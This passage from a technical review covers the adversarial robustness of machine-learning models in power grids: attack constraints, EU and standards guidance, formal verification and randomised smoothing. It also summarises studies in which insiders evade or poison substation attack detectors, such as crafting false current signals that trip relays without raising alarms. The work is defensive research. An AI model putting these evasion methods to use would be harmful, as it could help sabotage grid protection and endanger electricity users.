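Some perturbations produce inputs that an attacker could not send. A breaker is open or closed, so a status of 0.3 is meaningless. An attacker can't change the time of day in a demand forecast, and can't make the power entering a bus differ from the power leaving it without disturbing the residual. Vassilev and colleagues describe the same problem in computer security, where attacks designed for images produced network traffic that broke the rules that valid traffic follows. Researchers in that field responded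 by adding these rules to the search for adversarial inputs. A method by Sheatsley and colleagues learns the rules from data, then moves each adversarial input to a nearby one that obeys them.

Ignoring such limits can make a model look weaker or safer than it is. Chung and Zhang's attack on a voltage controller ignored the laws of circuits, which probably made the ordinary agent look weaker than it would be in practice. A model can look too safe when a tester runs an unrestricted attack and sees the alarm reject most of the results. A restricted search might have found inputs that don't trigger the alarm, so it is better to exclude impossible inputs from the start than to filter them out afterwards.

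### Training and test data from the same period

Grid data changes slowly from one reading to the next. If a developer shuffles a year of five-minute readings and sets aside a tenth for testing, most test cases will have a near-identical neighbour in the training data, recorded five minutes earlier or later. The model can then score well just because the test cases resemble training readings from the same day. The same problem arises when a developer cuts one recorded disturbance into overlapping windows and puts some in each set.

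Changes in the data matter for an attack test because the clean accuracy and the alarm threshold both come from the same data. A detector tuned on a mild spring may raise false alarms throughout a hot summer, and operators may respond by loosening the threshold, which lets an attacker alter the inputs more without setting off an alarm. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) treats such changes as a non-adversarial robustness problem, but in a control room they can also make attacks harder to detect.

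Published energy tests often use data with no dates or seasons, so they don't show how results change over the year. Chen, Lakshminarayana and Poor, for example, drew each bus's demand at random, so their training and test data had the same statistics. Such tests can miss weaknesses like that of Shi and colleagues' repair method, which worked less well after a seasonal shift.

The simple remedy is to split the data by date, training on the earlier part and testing on the later part, with a gap between them. The attacker's surrogate needs similar care, because training it on exactly the operator's data, as in the Swiss load-forecasting study, makes the attack look stronger than an outsider could manage.

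### What NIST and ISO/IEC offer a tester

The NIST taxonomy is most useful for describing the attacker. It classifies attacks by the stage at which they happen and by the attacker's goal, capabilities and knowledge. The goal may be to make the system unavailable, make it produce wrong outputs, or extract private information. The six capabilities include control over the model's inputs and the ability to submit queries. Two utilities that describe their tests in these terms can at least tell whether they tested against the same attacker.

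In their taxonomy, Vassilev and colleagues don't recommend how robust a model should be, because acceptable risk depends on the application, and they state that their guidance is voluntary. They also report that the field lacks reliable benchmarks, so results from different papers routinely can't be compared. A utility therefore has to choose its own attacks, budgets and pass mark.

*Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (ISO/IEC 24029-2, 2023) is an international standard that covers formal methods, which try to prove that a model has some property. A formal method produces a proof, a counterexample or an inconclusive result. An attack can supply only the counterexample, but the standard's definitions are also useful for attack tests.

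The domain is the set of inputs over which a claim is supposed to hold. Stability is the extent to which the output stays the same when the input varies within the domain. A stability claim must state the range of inputs, the range of outputs and the property expected. For a disturbance classifier, the claim might be that the label remains "line fault" for every set of ten voltages within 0.5% of those in one recorded line fault. ISO/IEC calls this a local property, because it concerns one recorded case. A global property covers all possible inputs and is easier to state when each input has a real-world meaning, as grid measurements do. The standard allows two models to be compared only if they perform the same task and are tested with the same criterion on the same domain. Many comparisons between published energy models would not meet this rule.

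The tester still has to decide how large the domain should be and how much stability is enough. Tjhay and colleagues add that the standard mainly suits classification and forecasting and has no performance metrics for the properties it defines. They devised their own metrics for control agents and left the thresholds for certifying an agent as safe to future work with the people who would rely on it.

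### Official guidance and the EU's legal duty

In December 2025, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and partner agencies from several other countries published joint principles for using AI securely in operational technology, the equipment and software that control physical processes. The principles are advisory, so operators can't be fined for ignoring them. The agencies recommend that operators understand the risks AI adds, consider whether a given use of AI justifies them, set up governance that includes continued testing, and keep human oversight and fail-safe arrangements.

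The EU's AI Act legally requires systems it classes as high-risk to resist adversarial inputs. *Article 15*, on the European Commission's website, says these systems must have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their lives. Paragraph 4 covers errors and faults, and suggests backup or fail-safe plans. Under paragraph 5, which covers attacks, technical measures must include, "where appropriate", ways to prevent, detect and respond to inputs designed to make a model err.

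A developer who tests only with noise and missing data would therefore have evidence for paragraph 4 and very little for paragraph 5. But the article contains no budget, list of attacks or minimum score. It calls for the European Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and ways of measuring robustness. Detailed standards were supposed to fill some of this gap, but the Commission reports that the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC missed their August 2025 deadline.

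The Act covers only some of the models that energy companies use. According to the European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* page, the high-risk category includes AI systems intended as safety components in the supply of electricity, gas, heating or water. McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, a law firm's summary of the Commission's draft guidelines, calls this category a narrow gateway because a system must meet several conditions at once to qualify.

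*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* amended the definition of a safety component in July 2026. The term now means a component that is intended to prevent or reduce risks to the health and safety of people or property, or whose failure endangers them. A system used solely for purposes such as efficiency, convenience or performance optimisation doesn't count unless its failure would endanger health and safety.

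An agent that automatically relieves overloaded lines would probably qualify, and a price forecast for a trading desk probably wouldn't. Demand forecasts are harder to classify. They are usually used to schedule generators cheaply, but in simulation a badly falsified forecast left some customers without power. A test of physical impact could therefore help decide both whether the duty applies and whether a system meets it.

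The same regulation postponed the duty, which was due to start on 2 August 2026. Article 15 will now apply from 2 December 2027 to high-risk systems in the critical-infrastructure category, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by the EU's product-safety laws. A system already in service by the relevant date comes under the rules only if its design changes significantly afterwards, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A privately owned utility could therefore keep running an older control model for years with no duty under the Act to test it against adversarial inputs.

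## Proving that no small change can alter a model's output

In the invented test with 1,000 disturbances, 600 labels stayed correct under both attacks, but a third attack might have changed some of them. For each of these 600, verification can either prove that no small change alters the label or find one that does, if the calculation finishes in time.

A proof uses the network's arithmetic to cover all the inputs in a region at once, which testing more inputs can't do. Stiasny, Chevalier and colleagues (2022) note in *Closing the Loop* that accuracy on test data is purely statistical and gives no indication of how a model behaves at untested points.

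### Turning a network into a mixed-integer programme

Most of this work deals with networks built from ReLU units. Each unit computes a weighted sum *u* of its inputs and outputs max(*u*, 0), so it passes on a positive sum and outputs zero for a negative one. If it were known which units were "on" (had a positive sum), the network would reduce to a single linear formula, and its minimum would be easy to find. The minimum is hard to find because different inputs in the region switch different units on and off.

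A mixed-integer linear programme handles this with yes-or-no variables. Suppose a unit's sum *u* always lies between *l* and *h*, where *l* is negative and *h* is positive. The verifier replaces *z* = ReLU(*u*) with four linear conditions and a variable *r* that must be 0 or 1:

*z* ≥ 0, *z* ≥ *u*, *z* ≤ *h* · *r*, *z* ≤ *u* − *l* · (1 − *r*).

When *r* is 0, the conditions force *z* to be zero. When *r* is 1, they force *z* to equal *u*. The solver then searches the region for the input that makes

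(score of the correct class) − (score of its rival)

as small as possible. If the minimum is above zero, the label can't change. If it is below zero, the input that produced it is an adversarial input.

With *n* units that could be on or off, there are up to 2ⁿ combinations. Solvers avoid checking most of them by using branch and bound, which splits the problem on the state of one unit, computes a quick lower bound for each half, and discards any half whose bound is above zero.

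### A worked example with two readings

Suppose a tiny model takes two voltages, *x*₁ and *x*₂, as fractions of nominal, and both read 1.0. It labels the grid "safe" if the score

ReLU(*x*₁ + *x*₂ − 1.5) − 2 · ReLU(*x*₁ − *x*₂)

is above zero. The score is 0.5 without an attack. The attacker may shift each reading by up to 0.1, so both lie between 0.9 and 1.1.

Simple interval bounds treat each part of the score separately. The expression *x*₁ + *x*₂ − 1.5 lies between 0.3 and 0.7. The difference *x*₁ − *x*₂ lies between −0.2 and 0.2, so its ReLU lies between 0 and 0.2. The score is therefore at least 0.3 − 0.4 = −0.1 and at most 0.7. This range includes scores below zero, so the bounds don't prove that the score stays positive. But a score of −0.1 is impossible, because *x*₁ would have to be 0.9 in one part of the formula and 1.1 in the other.

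Splitting on the sign of *x*₁ − *x*₂ removes the contradiction:

- If *x*₁ ≤ *x*₂, the penalty is zero and the score is *x*₁ + *x*₂ − 1.5, which is at least 0.3.
- If *x*₁ ≥ *x*₂, the score is −*x*₁ + 3*x*₂ − 1.5. It is smallest at *x*₁ = 1.1 and *x*₂ = 0.9, where it equals 0.1.

The true minimum is 0.1, so no permitted change can alter the label. For a budget ε, the minimum is 0.5 − 4ε, so the guarantee holds for budgets up to, but not including, 0.125. Interval bounds give 0.5 − 6ε instead, which would certify only budgets below about 0.083.

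### Faster but looser bounds

Interval arithmetic is the simplest form of bound propagation, which computes lower and upper limits on the network's values layer by layer. It is fast and never certifies a region that contains a failure, but it may fail to certify a safe region because its limits are too loose. They usually get looser with each layer.

A method called CROWN carries linear formulas through the network instead of pairs of numbers. It bounds the output of each uncertain unit between two straight lines. In the example, ReLU(*x*₁ − *x*₂) never exceeds 0.5 · (*x*₁ − *x*₂) + 0.1. Substituting this line shows that the score is at least 2*x*₂ − 1.7, which is at least 0.1. This bound is exact without any splitting, but in a larger network the gaps between the lines and the units' true outputs add up.

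Su and Zhao (2024), in *Neural Network Certification Informed Power System Transient Stability Preventive Control*, explain two refinements. α-CROWN adjusts the slopes of the lower lines to tighten the bound, and β-CROWN splits uncertain units when the bound is still too loose. The tool that combines them, α,β-CROWN, runs on graphics processors.

According to *Neural Networks for AC Optimal Power Flow* (2025), exact mixed-integer methods scale so poorly that researchers typically use them only to check moderately sized networks after training. The paper builds worst-case guarantees into training, so that the network learns to reduce its largest possible violation of the grid's limits.

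### The first guarantees for power grids

Venzke and Chatzivasileiadis (2019), in *Verification of Neural Network Behaviour*, presented the first verification framework for power systems. Their neural networks label an operating point "safe" if the grid would stay within its limits if any one line on a list went out of service. The inputs are quantities such as generator output, wind power and demand, each scaled from 0 to 1, so a 1% change to a 300-megawatt wind farm is 3 megawatts.

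The table shows the networks after the researchers set 80% of the weights to zero. The last column counts errors beyond those each network made on unchanged inputs.

| Grid and power-flow model | Inputs | ReLU units | Accuracy | Further cases that a 1% change makes wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9-bus, DC | 4 | 150 | 97.8% | 1.3% |
| 162-bus, DC | 17 | 400 | 99.7% | Under 1% |
| 14-bus, AC with stability | 4 | 150 | 99.8% | Under 1% |
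| 162-bus, AC with uncertain demand | 29 | 300 | 90.5% | 31.6% |

The 14-bus result is less impressive than it looks because only 15 of the 1,500 test cases were truly safe, so a model that always answered "unsafe" would have scored 99%. The network recognised 12 of the 15, but small changes to the inputs made it label three of those "unsafe", an error that would cause false alarms rather than hide a danger. Venzke and Chatzivasileiadis give the limit on these changes as 1%, but two of the altered inputs they list differ from the originals by 2.5%.

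The researchers also computed how far the inputs could move from a chosen point before the label changed. On the 9-bus grid, they started with all generation and demand at their maximum, where the grid is unsafe. The truly unsafe region extends over 53.7% of each input's range. The region that the networks always classified as unsafe was initially smaller, partly because the solver could choose inputs for which no generator could have balanced supply and demand. Excluding those inputs brought the result closer to the true value. On the 162-bus grid, the same correction raised the guaranteed region from 59.4% to 65.2%, close to the true value of 66.2%.

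Setting most of the weights to zero made these calculations feasible. On the 9-bus grid, it lowered accuracy by half a percentage point and shortened one proof from 473 seconds to about 2. On the 162-bus grid, the solver had found no answer for the original network after 50 minutes but finished the sparse one in 22 seconds.

Venzke and Chatzivasileiadis then used the counterexamples to improve the 9-bus network. They searched the training data, found 1,152 adversarial inputs, and added these to the training set before retraining. Accuracy on unseen cases rose from 97.8% to 99.5%. The share of cases where a 1% change to the input could make the output wrong fell from 1.3% to 0.7%, and for a 10% change it fell from 2.9% to 0.9%.

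Adversarial training often lowers accuracy on clean data, but the way the researchers selected inputs explains the improvement here. Before adding an input, they checked it with a conventional security calculation and left it out if the change had moved the grid across the real safety boundary. The retraining therefore added correctly labelled cases where the network's boundary was inaccurate. Stiasny and colleagues similarly use verification to decide where to collect more training data for a model of the stability of a proposed North Sea wind power hub.

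### Stability control with a certified margin

Su and Zhao applied verification to transient stability, the ability of generators to stay in step after a fault. They used a simulated 500-bus grid modelled on South Carolina, with 51 conventional generators and nine renewable plants. A neural network replaced the slow simulation and classified 99.15% of cases correctly.

The study tested 1,000 random operating points and allowed every generator, renewable plant and load to change by up to 5%. It ran projected gradient descent on each point first, then α-CROWN, and finally β-CROWN if the case was still unresolved.

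| Result | Share of points |
|---|---|
| The attack changed the label | 63.4% |
| α-CROWN proved the label constant | 29.7% |
| β-CROWN proved the label constant | 6.5% |
| Undecided | 0.4% |

The attack changed the network's label at 63.4% of the points, and verification settled nearly all of the remaining 36.6%. Su and Zhao call the proved cases "safe", but the proof shows only that the label stays the same. A 5% change throughout the grid can make a stable operating point truly unstable, so the 63.4% may include correct label changes as well as mistakes.

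Su and Zhao then used verification to choose generator settings. The cheapest plan that the network predicted to be stable cost $19,035.60. They allowed renewable output to vary by 20%, conventional generation by 8% and demand by 10%. The generators fell out of step in two of several hundred random simulations within those limits.

When verification fails, the method requires a larger stability margin and computes a new plan. The margin depends on the largest angle between any two generators after a fault. After seven rounds, the predicted angle had fallen from about 86 to 81 degrees, and the verifier proved that the classifier's label would hold for the new plan. This plan moved about 26 megawatts from one generator to another and cost $22.20 (0.1%) more.

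That protection costs very little, but the paper shows this for only one scenario. The proof also covers the neural network rather than the simulated grid, though Su and Zhao ran further simulations of the new plan at random points within the limits and found no instability.

### Power-flow networks in the verification competition

AC optimal power flow finds the cheapest generator settings that meet demand and respect the grid's limits under the full, nonlinear equations. A trained network can predict these settings quickly, but its predictions may break a limit. Because the network outputs numbers rather than a label, verification must prove that no demand in the input region leads to a violation larger than a stated tolerance. *GPU-Accelerated Verification of Machine Learning Models for Power Systems* (2023) built on α,β-CROWN to check a simpler version of the problem that uses linear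 power flow and includes the loss of a line.

The annual competition VNN-COMP compares verifiers on such tasks. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) describe its power-flow benchmark in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. The benchmark has nine networks with 4,000 to 680,000 parameters and 22 to 402 inputs. Verifiers check 69 claims about power balance, line limits, generator limits and voltages. The networks include the power-flow formulas, so a verifier has to handle sines, cosines and squares as well as ReLU units.

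*Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-Bound for General Nonlinearities* (2024) introduced the first method that could do this. It proved 22 of the 23 claims in an earlier version of the benchmark, and an attack disproved the other. In 2026, with an average limit of ten minutes per claim, the results for five of the tools were:

| Tool | Proved | Disproved | Open |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 62 | 6 | 1 |
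| Vibecheck | 60 | 6 | 3 |
| NeuralSAT | 45 | 3 | 21 |
| PyRAT | 34 | 6 | 29 |
| SuperSimple | 17 | 0 | 52 |

The benchmark's designers chose the regions and tolerances so that a simple projected gradient descent attack would find no violation. The 62 proofs are therefore a useful measure of verifiers' progress but a poor guide to how often a power-flow network would break a limit in general. The six counterexamples are more informative because the simple attack had missed them. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic tool that combines projected gradient descent with bound propagation, also missed all six.

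Verifiers can also be wrong. Across the competition's main track, Ladner and colleagues counted 955 wrong or unsupported answers from the verifier Agate. Its developer partly blames a late bug that corrupted its counterexamples. NeuralSAT had 94 such answers and α,β-CROWN had one. Vibecheck, which its developers built in two months with an AI coding assistant, had none. Running two independent verifiers seems sensible for an important model. The organisers eventually want to require proofs that a separate program can check.

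Rounding is another source of error, because most proofs assume exact arithmetic while the network runs on a computer that rounds every result. In one of Su and Zhao's examples, the verifier certified a 6% change with a margin of one ten-millionth, because it stops splitting as soon as the bound is above zero. The true margin may be larger, but an operator should ask for a proven margin that clearly exceeds the rounding error.

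### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing gives a guarantee without examining the model's internal structure, so it works for very large networks and for decision trees. The developer makes many copies of an input, adds random noise to each, and uses the label that the model returns most often. *On Certifying Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via Randomized Smoothing* (2020) describes how researchers first proposed this as a practical defence and later proved guarantees for it. Cohen and colleagues derived the tight guarantee for Gaussian noise.

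Suppose the noise in each reading has standard deviation σ, and the model returns the same label for a share *p* of all possible noisy copies, where *p* is more than half. Then no change with an L2 size below

*R* = σ · Φ⁻¹(*p*)

can alter the majority label. Φ⁻¹(*p*) is the point on the standard normal curve with a share *p* of the curve below it. If σ is 0.01 and *p* is 0.99, then Φ⁻¹(*p*) is 2.33 and *R* is 0.023.

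The developer can only estimate *p* from a sample. If all 200 copies return the same label, the developer can be 99.9% confident only that *p* is at least 0.966, which limits *R* to about 1.8σ. If 10,000 copies all agree, the limit rises to 3.2σ. Su and Zhao correctly object that sampling can never give complete certainty, but a 0.1% chance of error is probably small compared with the other uncertainties in a control room. The computation needed to run a model thousands of times for each decision may matter more.

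*Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) compares a certified guarantee with the results of actual attacks on a model that monitors computer networks. The model withstood attacks more often than the certificate guaranteed, by up to 30 percentage points. The paper attributes this gap to a cautious estimate from 200 noisy copies of each input. Part of the gap also arises because the attack figure excludes inputs that the model got wrong before any attack, while the certified figure includes them. The attacks were developed on a surrogate model, so stronger ones might have narrowed the gap.

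The L2 limit poorly suits changes spread over time. With *R* at 0.023, the label is guaranteed not to change if an attacker shifts one voltage reading by up to 2.3% of nominal. If the attacker shifts all ten readings in a set equally, the guarantee covers only 0.74% each. For a waveform of 640 samples, it covers 0.09% each, far less than the error of an ordinary sensor. A small, steady bias can therefore fall outside the guarantee even though no single reading looks wrong.

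More noise enlarges *R*, and a model that processes a long series may average some of the noise out. But the noise can also hide a brief disturbance that the model is supposed to recognise. *Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing* (2020) sets out a general form of the guarantee that depends on the chosen noise and measure of distance. In principle, noise that drifts slowly from one reading to the next could protect better against slow biases, as long as the model stayed accurate under it.

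For a control model, the certificate has to hold at every step. One changed action may put the grid in a different state, where certificates computed for the undisturbed run no longer apply.

### How large a network, and which region

The number of parameters is only a rough guide to difficulty. In the 2026 competition, α,β-CROWN proved all 18 claims about an image network with 138 million parameters. It settled only 63% of a set of 60 claims about other image networks, which the designer had selected to include very hard claims. Difficulty depends most on how many units could be either on or off within the region, and a wider region usually has more such units.

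Verifying larger grids still requires compromises. *A New Neural Network Paradigm for Scalable and Generalizable Stability Analysis* (2025) uses formal verification for small systems but only sampling for medium-sized ones, because proofs take more computation as systems grow. The paper argues that the two together make a rigorous guarantee for the medium-sized systems "almost assured". That may be a reasonable engineering judgement, but sampling can't rule out failures at points that weren't tested.

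A proof has to cover the input changes an attacker could make. A proof for small errors in every sensor doesn't cover an attacker who can set three of ten meters to any value. To cover that attacker, a verifier would have to let three readings vary over their full range and repeat the proof for each of the 120 possible sets of three. Many of these proofs would probably fail, which would be useful to know before installing the model.

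Most proofs also cover only inputs near a single operating point, so proofs about last year's operating points don't cover tomorrow's. Su and Zhao's verifier took 0.2 seconds per case on average, so an operator could run a new proof for each decision and use a conventional calculation when the proof failed. This seems more useful than a single certificate issued at installation, which would become invalid whenever the developer retrained or compressed the model.

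### A stable output can still be wrong

A label that can't change can still be wrong, as with the detectors that labelled every case an attack. A milder version of this problem appeared on the 9-bus grid, where the truly safe region around the point of lowest generation and demand extends over about 31.7% of each input's range. The region in which the sparse network was guaranteed to answer "safe" was slightly larger, so it included some operating points that were actually unsafe.

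Proving that a network's predictions are correct requires modeling the physics as well as the network. *Global Performance Guarantees for Neural Network Models of AC Power Flow* (Chevalier and Chatzivasileiadis, 2022) bounds the largest possible difference between a network's prediction and the solution of the true power-flow equations. The exact problem is intractable, so the method starts from a looser version that a solver can handle and tightens it step by step. On grids with 14, 57, 118 and 200 buses, its bounds were often far tighter than those from a leading commercial solver.

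Even a proof that a model correctly labels every slightly altered operating point does not rule out a successful attack. Venzke and Chatzivasileiadis count a changed label as an error only if it is wrong for the altered operating point, which is the right test if demand or wind has really changed. But if an attacker has falsified the readings, the grid is still at the original operating point, and a label that is correct for the false readings can be wrong for the grid. Near the safety boundary, even a perfect model would make this mistake. The operator can avoid it only by keeping the grid far enough from the boundary that no falsification within the assumed limits can move the readings across it, as Su and Zhao's larger stability margin is meant to do.

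## Why laboratory robustness differs from robustness in the field

Attack tests and robustness proofs both start with the numbers that enter a model. In the field, an attacker has to produce those numbers through real instruments, messages and software, on a grid that may have changed since the developer trained the model. Some of these differences make the real risk lower than laboratory results suggest, and others make it higher.

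### From features to real messages

Many models receive features that software computes from raw data, such as the average voltage over a second or the number of messages per minute. An attack computed on the features may require a combination of feature values that no real data could produce.

Suppose a detector receives the average (1.00), highest (1.02) and lowest (0.98) of ten voltage readings. An attack lowers the average to 0.95 and leaves the other two features unchanged. The detector may change its answer, but ten readings can't have an average below their lowest value. To bring the average down to 0.95, the attacker would have to lower some of the readings, which would also reduce the lowest value, and the detector might then give the correct answer again.

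The problem space consists of the signals and messages that an attacker would have to produce. Sánchez Collado adopts four conditions from Pierazzi and colleagues for a realistic attack in this space. The attacker must be able to make the change, the change must survive any processing before the model, and the altered message must look plausible and still achieve the attacker's aim.

Message formats lower the real risk, especially for models that monitor network traffic. A message in Modbus, a simple protocol common in industrial equipment, includes an address and a length. If the stated length doesn't match the content, the receiving device may reject the message. If the address changes, the message refers to a different value in the device and may no longer do what the attacker wanted. Formats offer much less protection to a model that uses measurements, because a slightly false voltage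 is still a valid number.

### Detectors in a laboratory substation

Sánchez Collado ran most of the experiments in the dissertation at the KASTEL Security Lab Energy in Karlsruhe. This testbed connects real controllers, protection relays and control software to simulated solar, wind and battery plants. It includes a digital substation with equipment from several manufacturers.

Two of the targets were detectors that look for attacks in Modbus traffic, one a linear classifier and the other a group of decision trees. The researchers recorded about four hours of normal traffic, then attacked the testbed and recorded that traffic too, which gave them 39,704 normal records and 1,150 attack records. They trained both detectors, then altered the address and the length in every attack record of the test set. The table gives the share of attack records that each detector caught.

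| Attack in the traffic | Detector | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flooding a device with messages | Linear | 94.8% | 0% |
| Flooding a device with messages | Decision trees | 94.8% | 1.0% |
| Changing data in transit | Linear | 88.9% | 0% |
| Changing data in transit | Decision trees | 88.9% | 100% |
| Intercepting traffic | Linear | 0% | 0% |
| Intercepting traffic | Decision trees | 5.6% | 0% |

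The alterations completely defeated the linear detector, but they made the decision trees better at catching changed data. Both detectors missed nearly all interception even before the alterations. The linear detector's overall accuracy of 99.6% did not reveal this weakness, because about 97% of the records were normal.

These results are only for altered features. The researchers changed the address by up to 59% of its recorded range and the length by up to 40%, but they never built the corresponding messages. Sánchez Collado acknowledges that the work stops short of a realistic attack. A device might reject the messages corresponding to some of the altered records, so the detection rates of 0% and 1% could be much too pessimistic. The dissertation gives no comparable figures for real messages.

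Sánchez Collado does apply realistic constraints to two other detectors, but in those tests the attacker poisoned the training data instead of altering the input of a finished model. One of these detectors checks the stream of digitised currents and voltages inside a substation and relies heavily on timestamps. Other researchers had already used false satellite signals to shift the clock of a commercial time server in a laboratory. Sánchez Collado shifted the timestamps in recorded data by amounts achieved in that experiment and retrained the detector. Its accuracy fell from 99.52% to between 93.30% and 97.78%, depending on how the clock drifted.

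Poisoning the same detector without realistic constraints reduced its accuracy less. Adding random noise to as many as eight features left accuracy at about 99%, although in the more effective versions the number of attacks labelled as normal rose from 81 to between 179 and 197. The two tests are too different for a fair comparison, because the false clock altered 68,303 of 84,000 records. Still, the results are a reason not to assume that realistic attacks are always weaker. A physical cause such as a wrong clock can affect thousands of records at once, which an attack on individual features might not do.

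The other detector detects replayed messages in a Siemens protocol. The attacker knew what kind of features it used, but not the model, and added harmless, valid messages while the operator was collecting training data. In the simulated poisoning, 1% more of these messages lowered accuracy from 98.86% to 92.39%, and 5% more lowered it to 68.44%. A detector that labelled everything an attack would have been about 62% accurate. Message formats gave no protection because every added message was valid.

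The dissertation's only physical attack on a trained model's input was the laser pointed at a control panel. The dissertation therefore doesn't show how much realistic constraints reduce the success of adversarial inputs against the substation detectors.

### Access to several meters

Laboratory attackers can often change every input. In the test on recordings from the western United States, for example, the attacker could alter readings from all 40 measurement units. An intruder who broke into one substation would normally control only that substation's readings, so the real risk is lower for any model that combines data from a wide area.

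The reduction may be smaller than one would expect from the number of meters. In the simulated 500-bus grid, an attacker who knew the classifier's parameters could defeat it by altering two or three of 95 units. One communication link or cloud service can also carry the readings of many devices, as it did for the solar installations in Xia's test.

Models inside a single substation benefit least from the difficulty of falsifying many measurements. Khaw, Abiri Jahromi and colleagues (2024) point out in *Evasive attacks against autoencoder-based cyberattack detection systems in power systems* that protection equipment has to act quickly and so relies on a few local measurements. An attacker there might need to falsify only one set of current readings. In earlier studies of a water treatment plant, by contrast, the detectors used all the sensors together, and an attacker had to manipulate most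 of them.

### Knowledge of the model

Many published attacks assume more knowledge than an outsider would have. A 2024 survey by Sánchez Collado and two colleagues covered 34 studies of attacks on smart-grid models. Ten of those studies considered only an attacker who knew the model completely.

In *Penetrating the Power Grid*, Mutua, Nadjm-Tehrani and Matoušek try to limit the attacker to realistic capabilities. They describe an attacker by its access to the training data, its knowledge of the features and the model, the feedback it gets from the model, and whether it can change real traffic or only features. Their attacker is an insider with administrative access who knows the features and can record similar data, but doesn't know the detector and can't test inputs on it.

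The data came from a testbed built by Mississippi State University and Oak Ridge National Laboratory, with two generators and four relays that each control a circuit breaker. Each record has 116 values from four phasor measurement units and 12 from control-room logs. Mutua and colleagues gave the defender and the attacker separate parts of the data. The attacker trained surrogate models and used them to compute perturbations for the defender's three detectors.

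The table gives each detector's accuracy. The last column is for an attack that changes only the most influential inputs.

| Detector | No attack | Fast gradient sign, ε = 0.001 | ε = 0.05 | ε = 0.45 | Most influential inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost (decision trees built in sequence) | 94.6% | 92.4% | 88.0% | 72.0% | 70.9% |
| Random forest (decision trees that vote) | 84.7% | 82.7% | 78.4% | 68.0% | 64.2% |
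| Naive Bayes (a simple probability model) | 57.4% | 55.3% | 52.9% | 32.1% | 29.3% |

These accuracies include normal records that the attacker left unchanged. Mutua and colleagues tested on equal numbers of normal and malicious cases, so XGBoost's drop of 6.6 percentage points at ε = 0.05 means that it missed roughly 13 more of every 100 attacks. That is serious, but much less than the near-total failures common when the attacker knows the model. Naive Bayes was a poor detector even without an attack, so its results matter little.

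In the study by Mutua and colleagues, the attacker's knowledge is more realistic than the attacker's signals. They describe a detector that examines network traffic, but their data consist mostly of electrical measurements. They state that their attack stays within the limits of real traffic but don't describe a step that enforces those limits. They altered recorded features with a standard software toolkit and didn't send the result to any device. They also don't convert ε, the limit on the size of each change, into volts or amperes, so it is hard to tell which of the tested values a real insider could achieve.

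The real risk is lower when the attacker is an outsider with limited knowledge of the model, but not much lower when the attacker helped build or install the system. Mutua and colleagues cite German government guidance that counts maintenance firms, software developers and suppliers among potential insiders. A test that assumes full knowledge of the model is therefore a reasonable worst case for a utility that buys its models from a vendor.

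### A detector that guards protective relays

Khaw and colleagues assumed this kind of attacker, targeting a detector that protects overcurrent relays. These relays disconnect a line when its current exceeds a set threshold, so someone who falsified the current readings could make one disconnect a healthy line.

The detector is an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses its input and then tries to reconstruct it. If *f* is the compression and *g* the reconstruction, the error is

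‖*g*(*f*(*x*)) − *x*‖².

The detector's network learns to reconstruct windows of 240 current samples like those it saw in training, so an unfamiliar signal should produce a large error and trigger an alarm. In the test, the detector caught every crude attack, including very high false currents, and raised no false alarms.

An adversarial input needed a current high enough to trip the relay and a reconstruction error below the alarm threshold. Khaw and colleagues gradually adjusted a starting signal to meet both conditions, and report that the resulting attacks evaded the detector 100% of the time.

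The attack succeeded when it started from a simulated fault on a much smaller and quite different grid, but never when it started from scaled-up normal current from the target grid. The attacker therefore needed to know what a fault looks like, but didn't need recordings from the target substation. Keeping those recordings secret would help less than keeping the detector's parameters secret.

The experiment simulated both the grid and its communications. Khaw and colleagues don't report how many attacks the 100% figure covers, and their data are confidential. In their setup, the relay tripped if the highest sample exceeded the threshold. A relay that filters the waveform first, or waits for the current to stay high, might not respond to the same signal. The study is good evidence that an insider could fool this detector, but weaker evidence that the false signal would open a real breaker.

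### Timing, rounding and filtering

Timing lowers the real risk from an attacker who has to respond to each new reading. Control-centre readings arrive every few seconds, but a digital substation transmits thousands of current and voltage samples per second, so the attacker has no time to calculate a gradient before the next sample arrives.

Many laboratory tests score isolated windows of a signal, so they also miss a difficulty that attackers face with continuous signals. Khaw and colleagues first computed their false windows separately and then joined them. Each window passed the detector alone, but the joins contained small jumps that the detector could recognise as an attack. They had to solve this problem before the attack worked on a continuous signal.

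An attacker can avoid both problems by preparing the signal in advance, as with a universal perturbation. This is easiest when the false signal replaces the true measurement completely, as it did for the relay.

Rounding and filtering also usually lower the real risk, as long as they happen after the attacker changes the data. Suppose an attacker shifts voltage readings alternately by +0.01 and −0.01. A filter that averages each pair removes the perturbation completely, but a constant shift of +0.01 passes through unchanged. Filters therefore protect well against the rapidly alternating patterns that gradient attacks often produce, but very little against a steady bias. An attacker who knows the filter can also search for a perturbation that survives it.

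### Other safeguards and time to observe

Testing the model alone overstates the real risk because it leaves out the residual check, the protection equipment and the operator. These safeguards reduce the risk only slightly if they use the same false readings as the model.

A detector with zero robust accuracy against an insider can still give useful protection against everyone else. Khaw and colleagues note that without a detector, any signal that exceeds the relay's threshold and time limit will trip the relay, whatever the signal's shape. To fool the detector, an attacker needs its parameters, a realistic fault signal and a good deal of calculation.

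Attackers in the field can have more time, however, which makes the real risk higher. A laboratory attack may stop after 20 steps or 1,000 queries. An intruder who remains in a network for months can record how the readings vary through the day, train a better surrogate model and wait until the grid is under strain. The attacker in Sánchez Collado's test of the Siemens protocol learned which traffic the detector flagged by watching whether the operators reacted.

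The longer an attacker observes a system, the more chances the defender has to discover the intrusion, and experiments that trigger alarms leave evidence. Passive recording leaves much less evidence, but moving target defence can make old recordings useless.

### When the grid changes

Changing grid conditions can make a model fail even without an attacker. In *Robustness Analysis of AI Models in Critical Energy Systems*, Dogoulis, Jimenez and colleagues (2024) tested neural networks that predict the current on every line from the power and voltage at each bus. An earlier study they cite found that one such network was about 145 times faster than the conventional calculation on a large grid.

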